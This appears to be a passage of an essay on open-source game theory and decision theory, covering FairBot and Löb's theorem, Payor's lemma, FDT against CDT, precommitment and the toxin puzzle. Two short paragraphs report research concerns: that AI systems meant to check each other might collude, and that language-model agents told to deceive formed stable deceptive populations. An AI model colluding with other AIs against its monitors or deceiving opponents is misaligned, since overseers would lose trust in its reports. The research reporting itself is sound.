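Line 5 of the FairBot proof has the form □T → T, like the axioms that make Self-PA inconsistent, but PA proves it from the code of two programs that cooperate when they find certain proofs. Line 5 is a fact about those programs and concerns only the statement T. By Löb's theorem, PA can then prove that both programs cooperate. This adds no axioms to PA, so its consistency is unaffected.

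The player who submits FairBot assumes that PA is sound when she relies on FairBot not to be exploited, but FairBot's code doesn't contain that assumption. She makes it from outside PA, about a fixed system, much as PA+1 assumes that PA is sound. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, cooperate with it, and score 0 points. A player who rewrote FairBot to search for proofs in Self-PA would be sure to get this result, since Self-PA proves that every opponent cooperates.

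FairBot can still be criticized for ignoring the payoffs, as was the agent that counts an act as rational because it will choose it. FairBot's rule does depend on something other than its own verdict, since it requires defection against DefectBot whatever FairBot goes on to do. But the theorem can lead to bad outcomes as easily as good ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a mirror image of FairBot named CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the two acts exchanged. The obedient agent with the banknotes had the same weakness. To prefer FairBot's rule to CupodBot's, somebody has to compare 3 points with 2, and that comparison uses a fixed standard.

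### Programs with limited time

FairBot as defined can't run on a real computer, because to defect it would have to rule out infinitely many possible proofs. Critch fixes this with a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. This seems to bring the stalemate back, because a proof about the result of that search would seem to need more than k characters.

His bounded version of Löb's theorem shows otherwise. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If one can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. (The full theorem allows limits other than k, provided they grow fast enough.) The proof is a general argument of fixed length with the number k filled in, so it doesn't have to trace the search step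 by step. Large numbers are short to write, and even 10 to the power of 100 takes only 333 binary digits. As k grows, the limit therefore soon exceeds the length of the proof, and the search succeeds.

Critch extends the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other does, if each allows longer proofs for opponents with long code and both length limits are large enough. The programs can otherwise be different. A search through all texts of up to k characters is finite but impractically long for any useful k, and Duclaux and colleagues prove theorems about what their programs do without running the searches.

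They also settle a match that earlier work had left open, between FairBot and CupodBot with the same proof limit. The axioms of their proof system treat "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so exchanging the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program into the other, so either both proof searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot defected, which can't happen in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 5 points, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

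Limiting the length of proofs is harder for PrudentBot, because it has to prove that another program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than the limit. Consider a program that looks for a proof of up to k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. A successful search would prove something false, so the search fails and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must therefore be longer than k characters. With unlimited searches, PrudentBot avoids this problem by using the stronger system PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues explain that with limited searches one can only allow more characters, and that whether the proof ever fits depends on an unsolved problem about how long a system's proof that it has no short contradiction must be.

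They checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months. The check is good evidence that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe any real encounter.

### Payor's lemma

The argument is shorter if the agents' programs are written differently. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each member cooperate if and only if PA proves □x → x ("if PA proves that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates"). James Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The members' rule meets this condition, so they all cooperate. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, interprets □x → x as the claim that the group is trustworthy.

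| Line | PA proves | In Critch's reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | Ordinary logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. | Necessitation and distribution, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. | The members' code |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
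| 5 | □(□x → x) | It is verifiably trustworthy. | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates. | Lines 3 and 5 |

Löb's proof needed a specially constructed sentence and a third fact about provability, internal necessitation. This proof needs neither, and it covers groups of any size. We still need Löb's theorem for FairBot, because FairBot's code supplies line 4 but not line 3.

Line 4 follows from the members' code, so the word "trustworthy" does not add Self-PA's axiom as an assumption. The rule is also safe. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it proves x, so if PA is sound, no member cooperates unless everyone does.

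The lemma might extend to agents that are uncertain about each other. *Payor's Lemma*, an online entry last edited in May 2026, says that a version with probabilities may be possible for the lemma but doesn't seem possible for Löb's theorem. This would matter a good deal because real agents seldom have proofs about each other.

### Which agreement?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs can sustain many agreements besides the obvious one, mutual cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a general result that conditional programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure alone. Suppose the first player's program cooperates 80% of the time, provided the second player's program always cooperates. If it does, the first player averages 3.4 points and the second 2.4. The second player prefers this to getting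 2, but conditional commitments can also cause conflict, because she could instead submit a program that cooperates 80% of the time only if the first player's always cooperates. If both players submit such programs, neither program finds the proof it needs and both players get 2.

Players can therefore learn whether they have an agreement by reading each other's code, but they still need a way to choose one. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems and note that programs like FairBot turn any game into a problem of coordination or bargaining. They expect more trouble with three players, who might have to divide a prize and would lose it if no majority agreed on a split.

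A game of pure conflict may have no equilibrium when it is played by proof-based programs. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that when the players submit such programs, either player can answer any random mixture of programs the other uses with a reply that wins almost every time. This version of the game therefore has no equilibrium, while the ordinary version has one in which each player tosses a coin.

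### How much of the code must the players see?

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the setting, and human insight into other people only a very distant analogue of it. Oesterheld thinks the model applies more literally to software. For example, an organisation that uses a program to decide how much to give to various charities could publish its code, though it could also keep it secret.

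Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases in between. In their model, a program receives only probabilities for which program it faces. They prove that cooperation disappears if each player can always swap her program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to her opponent. A player who can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing what her opponent sees will gain by doing so, as in the original dilemma. Testing a program doesn't solve this if the program can distinguish the test from the real game.

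They also computed what happens in a library of eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. With fully readable code, there were three kinds of equilibrium: full cooperation, full defection, and cooperation with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the limited FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. When they blurred the programs' information, cooperation generally fell, except in some narrow ranges where the programs had very little information.

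The choice of programs affects these figures. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. With eight programs, but assuming the opposite answer to the unsolved problem about proof length, 95.9% did. The general pattern seems fairly robust for programs of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues don't regard it as good news, because they worry that AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead.

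Language models can read code without proving anything about it, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies* proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all of 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the strategies, and for 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would presumably do better, but this question is much easier than FairBot's because the opponent never reacts to anything.

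In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played 10 rounds. The agents could then read the code their opponents had used and write new programs. Each of the 10 runs had 10 such cycles. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when that would help their score. The programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first cycle and much less after that. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simpler programs, mostly variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

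That result has little bearing on cooperation through proof, because in a repeated game a player can reward and punish what she has already seen, so she has less need to read code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled long-run competition between the three types of agent, all-honest and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers displaced both other types. None of the agents had to prove anything about its opponent, and no one has yet tried a one-shot game between language models that must prove things about each other.

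## How does precommitment differ from choosing as one would want to be predicted?

Few agents can show each other their source code, so most have to win trust in other ways. An agent can precommit, for instance by signing a contract that makes breaking a promise expensive. Or she can be someone who keeps promises when nothing forces her to, and rely on other people to notice. Both approaches can lead to the same act, but they have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

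Philosophers often discuss the difference using Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 there. She has no money with her, she will never meet him again, and nothing can make her pay once she arrives. The driver leaves without her if he thinks she won't pay. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, counts being left behind as a loss of $1,000,000 and supposes that the driver judges correctly 70% of the time. Suppose also that, for $100, she can arrange a contract under which she owes $5,000 if she withholds the $1,000.

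### What a contract changes

Without the contract, a hitchhiker who follows CDT will refuse to pay. By the time she reaches town, the driver has already taken her there, so paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. She knows this while she is still in the desert, so her promise to pay is a lie. The driver sees through it 70% of the time, which makes her expected loss $700,000.

If she signs the contract, she pays in town, because paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs $5,000. The driver can read the contract and doesn't have to judge her character. She loses $1,100 in total. CDT recommends signing because her signature causes the driver to take her, and signing would be worthwhile even if the contract cost almost $699,000.

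In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who are bargaining often benefit from making one of their own options worse. Companies, for example, benefit from the right to be sued because it lets them make promises that others will believe. Schelling also described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that she will identify him. She would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free she would have no reason to keep that promise. Schelling suggested that she confess a damaging secret to the kidnapper, which he could reveal if she talked.

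This kind of commitment also has to be visible. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which Row moves first and Column second. The table gives the moves plainer names and lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column keeps faith | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays safe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by taking advantage, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column gives up 0.2 points to rule out taking advantage, Row can safely trust, and Column ends up with 2.8. But if Row doesn't learn of the commitment, Row still plays safe, and Column loses the 0.2 points and gets the worst outcome in the table. Yudkowsky adds that Column would be wiser to make a conditional commitment to keep faith only if Row trusts.

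People also precommit because they expect their own preferences to change. Ulysses got his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. The ropes were meant to restrain him, so they would have worked even if the Sirens had known nothing about them. The hitchhiker's preferences, by contrast, don't change, since both in the desert and in town she would most like to be rescued and keep her money. She signs the contract to influence the driver, so it is useless if he doesn't know about it.

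### How TDT and FDT reach a decision

An agent that follows FDT pays the driver without a contract because it evaluates acts differently from CDT. In the version of CDT that Topper describes, which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, the agent has a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she removes the arrows that lead into it, supposes that she performs it, and recalculates only its effects. The driver's decision isn't an effect of what she does in town, so in her calculation it stays the same whether she pays or refuses.

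Yudkowsky's TDT adds the agent's decision procedure to the diagram, and FDT does the same. An FDT agent decides as follows:

1. She includes a point in the diagram for the output of her decision procedure in this problem. Arrows run from it to her act, to the acts of any copies of her, and to any prediction that someone bases on how she decides.
2. She supposes that the output is "pay", and ignores whatever would normally have determined it.
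3. She recalculates everything that depends on the output and leaves the rest alone.
4. She works out the expected value of the result.
5. She does the same for "refuse" and adopts the output with the higher expected value.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, sum this up as asking which output of this very function would have the best outcome. Let x be what the agent knows about the problem and o a possible outcome. EDT, CDT and FDT all weight the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results. To evaluate an act a, EDT uses P(o | x, a), the probability of o given that she performs a. CDT uses P(o | x, do(a)), where "do" stands for removing the arrows into the act. FDT uses P(o | x, do(FDT(x) = a)), which removes the arrows into the procedure's output instead.

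In the hitchhiker's case, if the output is "pay", there is a 0.7 probability that the driver takes her and she loses $1,000, and a 0.3 probability that he leaves her behind by mistake. Her expected loss is $300,700. If the output is "refuse", it is $700,000, the same as for the follower of CDT. FDT therefore recommends paying, and with these amounts it would do so even if the driver were right only 50.03% of the time. EDT recommends refusing, because an agent who is already in town can learn nothing more about the driver from her own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this case as one where FDT does better than both CDT and EDT.

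FDT and EDT also disagree in the medical Newcomb problem, where the correlation has nothing to do with the decision procedure. In Topper's version, a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and 80% of people with the gene get cancer, compared with 20% of those without it. If cancer is worth −100 and the pleasure of smoking +5, EDT assigns an expected value of −60 to smoking and −26 to abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does, because the gene is not a prediction of anyone's decision and stays the same whatever the procedure's output.

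Under FDT, the agent must still make a strange supposition in town. She can see that the driver took her, yet she reasons that if she refused to pay, he would probably have left her in the desert. Topper replies that CDT's supposition is no more realistic, since it varies her act but holds the prediction fixed, even though the prediction was based on the procedure that produces the act. He concludes that we should judge the theories by their results.

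### Commitment without a contract

Topper says FDT offers "costless commitment". An FDT agent who faces an accurate predictor treats her way of deciding as if it were a public commitment. She then makes the choice she would have wanted to precommit to, without paying for a contract or needing an earlier chance to sign one. Topper adds that this works better the more accurate the predictor is.

The hitchhiker with a contract loses $1,100, including the $100 fee for the contract. The FDT agent without one loses $300,700 on average, because the driver misjudges her 30% of the time and leaves her behind. An FDT agent would therefore sign the contract too if she had the chance. With these figures, she would do better without it only if the driver misjudged fewer than about one honest traveller in 10,000.

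Yudkowsky offers a test for when an agent shouldn't need to pay for a commitment. If people who bind themselves in advance do exactly as well, apart from the cost, as people who make the same choice without binding themselves, then an agent who needs to bind herself is inconsistent over time. Newcomb's problem passes this test, because the predictor foresees one-boxing as reliably in people who haven't committed to it as in people who have. The hitchhiker's case passes only if the driver can judge a hitchhiker's honesty as reliably as he can check a contract. Yudkowsky says McClennen's game may not pass, since Column may have to do something that Row can verify.

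A follower of CDT will object that people who bind themselves cause the good outcome, while those who choose on the spot merely receive it. Yudkowsky replies with a case that puts EDT in a similar position. Each participant in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate and comes with a $1,000,000 prize. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with no prize. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Among past participants who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

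At the moment of choice, EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it recommends chocolate. Before the participant drinks the soda, her choice of flavour is no evidence of which soda she will get, so EDT values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and one to chocolate at $500,000. If she follows EDT, she would therefore commit to an act that she would otherwise refuse, although its payoff is the same either way. Yudkowsky argues that if this reversal can't be excused on the grounds that the act is different news at different times, CDT's own reversal can't be excused on the grounds that the act has different effects. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that only outcomes matter, which someone who accepts CDT will deny.

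The table compares the two methods in the hitchhiker's case.

| | Precommitment | Choosing as one would want to be predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Before the driver decides | In town, when payment is due |
| **Change to the options** | Refusing now costs $5,000 | None |
| **Cost** | $100 | No fee, but a risk that the driver misjudges her |
| **What the driver must know** | That the contract exists and a court will enforce it | How she will decide |
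| **If he predicts her choice wrongly** | Little changes, because he can rely on the contract | He leaves an honest traveller behind, or gives a dishonest one a free ride |

### An evolutionary test

Topper compared the theories' results by simulation. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Players scored 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type that was correct 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the population died and copies of other agents replaced them, with low scorers more likely to die and high scorers more likely to be copied. Another 0.1% of the agents changed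 to a random type.

The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points a round, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators, and they later took over the population. When the signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over. They could also overcome a large initial majority of defectors, but only with random changes of type. Without those, the population stayed at about nine defectors to every FDT agent.

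Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the larger box only if it expects the agent to leave the smaller sum when she sees both boxes full. Topper points out that this has the same structure as the hitchhiker's case, since in both the agent sees that the prediction was favorable and then decides whether to give something up. With sums of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time, an FDT agent could expect 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT took over quickly, even when the whole population began with CDT. When Topper drew the sums and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three runs was right 69% of the time.

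FDT did less well in a guessing game where the winning number is two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when they estimated the average, and concedes that this makes their reasoning rather shallow, so even this partial success is weak evidence about CDT.

The simulations are most useful for showing how well agents must read each other before FDT outperforms CDT. They are a weaker argument for adopting FDT, because no agent could send the signal of an FDT agent and then defect. An impostor who did so would have got 10 points whenever an FDT agent believed the signal. The CDT agents also couldn't sign contracts. Topper showed that FDT can beat CDT without precommitment, but a defender of CDT might reply that these agents needed a way to bind themselves rather than a better theory.

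### Is it a fault to need binding?

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne give that reply on behalf of standard decision theory, by which they mean maximising expected utility at each choice. In one of their cases, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and being expelled is worth −10. Accepting any particular piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up at −9, even though she knew from the start that she would.

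If Eve could bind herself in advance to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, conclude that binding can save perfectly rational agents from certain losses, but deny that agents who cannot bind themselves are any less rational. They also argue that Eve's sequence of choices cannot be irrational if no single choice was, because people only ever face one decision at a time. Others find such cases more worrying. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* notes that Eve can be exploited in the same way as someone with circular preferences, though her preferences have no obvious defect.

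Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the underlying assumption the Binding Principle. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra options, each of which leads directly to the result of some plan, or she might have enough willpower to carry out any plan she makes. Only the extra options would help Eve, because even with unlimited willpower she would accept every piece if she still followed standard decision theory at every step.

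The principle also affects the dispute between CDT and EDT. Defenders of EDT ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich if they are so smart, since one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with the million. Arntzenius answered with a case where EDT does worse. The Yankees will play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose it. In either case EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because a win then pays $2 instead of $1 and a loss costs $1 instead of $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while a follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

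An EDT agent who could bind herself before hearing the predictions would bet on the Yankees too, so under the Binding Principle her losses are no objection to EDT. But binding doesn't always help CDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before a CDT agent was born, nothing she does can cause it to fill the box, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. CDT therefore loses one of its main replies to the question about riches under the principle.

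Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. A problem in which the agent can bind herself is different from one in which she can't, so a theory's recommendation in one doesn't justify its recommendation in the other. He accepts a weaker claim, that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could have avoided the bad result without the agent binding herself. But some theories can avoid it, including one that Meacham constructs and calls cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does now what she would have bound herself to do at the outset. She ranks complete strategies by their expected value, using her initial beliefs and preferences, and does what the best one prescribes for her present situation. This rule permits Eve to stop and requires the hitchhiker to pay.

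Cohesive decision theory is similar to FDT, and its advice can also be hard to accept. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going, regardless of how likely she is to drink.

Both sides in this debate assume that it counts against a theory if people who follow it do badly by its own standards, at least when no excuse is available. Fullhart (2023) disagrees in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*. He calls a theory directly self-defeating if people can follow it successfully and still achieve its aims less well than they would have by acting differently. A theory of self-interest is self-defeating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as most philosophers accept. Fullhart argues that a directly self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide choices and provide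 a standard for criticising them.

In one of Fullhart's examples, a 20-year-old Russian nobleman will inherit $100,000 at 60. He is a radical now but knows he will be a conservative by then. He can sign a binding contract that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to radical causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to conservative ones. At each age, he most wants to fund only the causes he then supports, but he would rather fund neither side than both, because the gifts cancel out. If he acts on his present aims each time, he signs the contract at 20, donates to conservative causes at 60, and gets a result he considers worse at both ages than giving nothing. So a binding contract can cause self-defeat as well as prevent it. If Fullhart is right, the hitchhiker's fate under CDT is not in itself a reason to reject CDT, though his argument doesn't show that CDT gives her good advice.

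### Schwarz's case against FDT

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). He imagines a woman with a secret that would ruin her if it got out. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep quiet, and she is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. FDT tells her to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can foresee a refusal. Schwarz finds this advice insane because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

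Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. Similarly, a traveller who has reached town is $1,000 better off if she refuses to pay. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. In reply to a reader, Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, which is what Topper measured. He thinks a fairer test would compare the theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but he acknowledged that he couldn't prove this test was the right one either.

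Some readers answered that an FDT agent would never face the blackmail, which is true if the blackmailer is infallible, but Schwarz's blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes. A LessWrong reader suggested instead that the person deciding might be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's mind, and that refusing would probably prevent the blackmail. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The suggestion explains FDT's advice to people who already accept it, but gives others little reason to follow it.

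FDT can also make bad recommendations to somewho faces no predictor. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. In this case FDT agents lead much worse lives than CDT agents, and Schwarz sees no meaningful sense in which they do better on average.

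A more technical objection is that FDT asks the agent to suppose that its procedure gives outputs it doesn't in fact give. The procedure is a mathematical function, so this supposition is mathematically false for all but one of the possible outputs, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends paying, then from the supposition that it recommends refusing, one could derive both that a refuser would die in the desert and that she would get a free ride. The five-and-ten agent had the same problem with the act it didn't perform. Yudkowsky and Soares list the problem as open, and Topper says that nobody yet knows how to construct FDT's diagrams from data. Schwarz suggests that the agent might instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is at least possible, since such people exist.

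He thinks a simpler way to design agents that cooperate and resist blackmail is to change what they care about. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if she follows CDT. A hitchhiker who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt about cheating the driver will pay him. Her guilt makes paying the best option by her own preferences when she gets to town, but the driver could still misjudge what kind of person she is.

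### FDT as advice about commitments

Much of the disagreement disappears if we treat FDT as a theory of which commitments to make. Both CDT and FDT imply that, in the desert, becoming someone who pays would be worth a good deal to the agent. They differ only on what she should do in town if she never bound herself. Schwarz allows that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, and he compares FDT to older proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, which also respond to cases of this kind. On this reading, the engineer would use FDT to decide what to build, while an agent would use CDT to choose among the options she has.

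This compromise gives up much of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, since they say that paying is rational in itself. Under the compromise, a hitchhiker who made no commitment in the desert would have no reason to pay, and it would remain an open question whether a merely mental commitment would give her one. CDT and FDT would also still disagree about what to do after the forecast. According to CDT, committing to one box then has no benefit, but FDT still recommends taking one box. Schwarz also points out that the engineer would be wrong to build an FDT agent if someone offered good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents.

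### Incompatible demands

So far the driver has asked for a fixed price of $1,000. If he can tell that the hitchhiker will honour any promise that leaves her better off than dead, he could ask for $900,000. She would then prefer him to foresee that she will refuse to pay more than $1,000. Likewise, he would like her to believe that he will drive on unless she pays $900,000. If both really are that stubborn, he drives on with nothing and she stays in the desert, although any price in between would have left both better off.

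People who precommit can run into this as well. The advantage goes to whoever makes a commitment known before the other has made one, so both have reason to hurry, and each may commit before learning that the other has. Schelling warned that a bargainer who takes an immovable position risks a breakdown if the other side cannot concede enough. But a bargainer bound by a contract with a limited penalty can still back down. If the hitchhiker had agreed to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $1,000, she could still pay the driver's demand and the penalty, a total of $905,000, which is less than she would lose by staying.

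When two parties rely on prediction, it may be unclear who should adapt to whom. Each may hope that the other will foresee a refusal and lower the demand, much as two programs can each hold out for the larger share. Better prediction doesn't necessarily help. Each may correctly foresee that the other will refuse and still not give in, reasoning that people who give in attract larger demands. If Schwarz's blackmailer is as stubborn as his victim, she refuses to pay the $1, he reveals her secret, and she exposes him as a blackmailer.

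## Does having decided to act give a reason to act?

Suppose the hitchhiker signs no contract but decides, while still in the desert, that she will pay. Her decision adds no penalty for refusing once she is in town. If it nevertheless gives her a reason to pay, she can become trustworthy without arranging a penalty. Otherwise, she will have no more reason to pay than if she had never decided, and a driver who understands this has little reason to take her.

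### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a case in 1983 that isolates this question. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read her intentions at midnight. If she has earned the money, it will be in her account by morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks. She may not arrange a penalty for not drinking or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

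A day's illness seems a small price for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either have arrived or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can see tonight where this leads:

1. Tomorrow afternoon she will have a reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
2. She expects to be rational and to remember the facts, so she expects not to drink.
3. She can't intend to do something that she expects not to do.
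4. So she can't intend tonight to drink, and she won't get the money.

The third step relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people use intentions to plan. Someone who intends to drink the toxin cancels tomorrow's dinner, which makes sense only if she expects to drink it. As White explains in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, it then seems irrational to intend to do something while believing that one probably won't. Such an intention may still be possible, but its irrationality is enough for the puzzle, which is about what a rational person can do.

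The prize gives her a strong reason to want the intention. But people form intentions by considering reasons for the act, and the prize isn't a reason to drink. Similarly, if someone offered her $1,000,000 to believe that 2 + 3 is 54, she would wish she could believe it, but she would have no more evidence for it than before.

### Gauthier's answer and MacIntosh's objection

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks she should judge the plan as a whole. If she intends to drink and then drinks, she ends up $1,000,000 richer after a day's illness. Without the plan she gets nothing. He holds that if it was rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out. Someone who accepts this can expect to drink, so she can form the intention.

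Gauthier holds that an agent must choose her plan by a fixed standard, its payoffs, so merely deciding on an act doesn't make it rational. If she decided to drink the toxin for no prize, for example, her decision would give her no reason to drink. Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason to adopt a plan is also a reason to carry it out when the time comes.

In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) argues that having decided to act doesn't give a reason to act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gauthier recommends becoming a constrained maximiser, someone who cooperates with others of the same kind and otherwise defects. If the players can see each other's characters, two constrained maximisers will get 3 points each. MacIntosh agrees that this disposition may benefit a player while her opponent is still deciding. Once he has chosen to cooperate, its only remaining effect is to lower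 her score by 2 points, so by Gauthier's own test she should then adopt a disposition to defect. If she can, her opponent will foresee it and defect too. If her disposition is irrevocable, she will cooperate, but only because she can't do otherwise, and MacIntosh doesn't count that as acting rationally. The same argument applies to the toxin puzzle, because once the money has arrived, the plan to drink the toxin can only make the agent ill.

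Gauthier could reply that she should keep the commitment that was best when she made it. MacIntosh answers that after the other player has chosen, a commitment to defect is also best when she makes it, and is more recent. He allows that cooperating might be rational if the theory specified a single moment for assessing commitments. Meacham's cohesive decision theory does specify one, since it always uses the agent's initial beliefs and preferences. Gauthier could also specify a moment, but he would have to justify his choice.

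MacIntosh's more basic objection is that a person has a reason to do something only if she wants to do it for its own sake or thinks it will get her something else she wants. Neither is true of drinking the toxin. If she drinks out of loyalty to a principle she adopted because it benefited her, one can ask why she kept the principle after it stopped doing so.

MacIntosh's own remedy is to change the agent's preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's original preferences lead others to defect against her, so by those same preferences she would do better to replace them. Coming to like mutual cooperation best may not be enough. Suppose both players value mutual cooperation at 40, defecting alone at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, both acts have an expected value of 25, so the players still have no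 reason to cooperate. MacIntosh therefore proposes that they acquire a preference for cooperating with people who have the same preference.

The woman with the toxin would have to become someone who wants to drink it. In the afternoon she would drink it because she wanted to, and she would have no motive to change back, since she would judge by her new preferences. The constrained maximiser does have that motive, because she keeps her old preferences. But if the woman with the toxin can't form an intention just because it pays, it is unclear how she could form a desire for that reason. Schwarz's guilty hitchhiker avoids this problem only because she already minds cheating people.

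### Planning for one's own later states of mind

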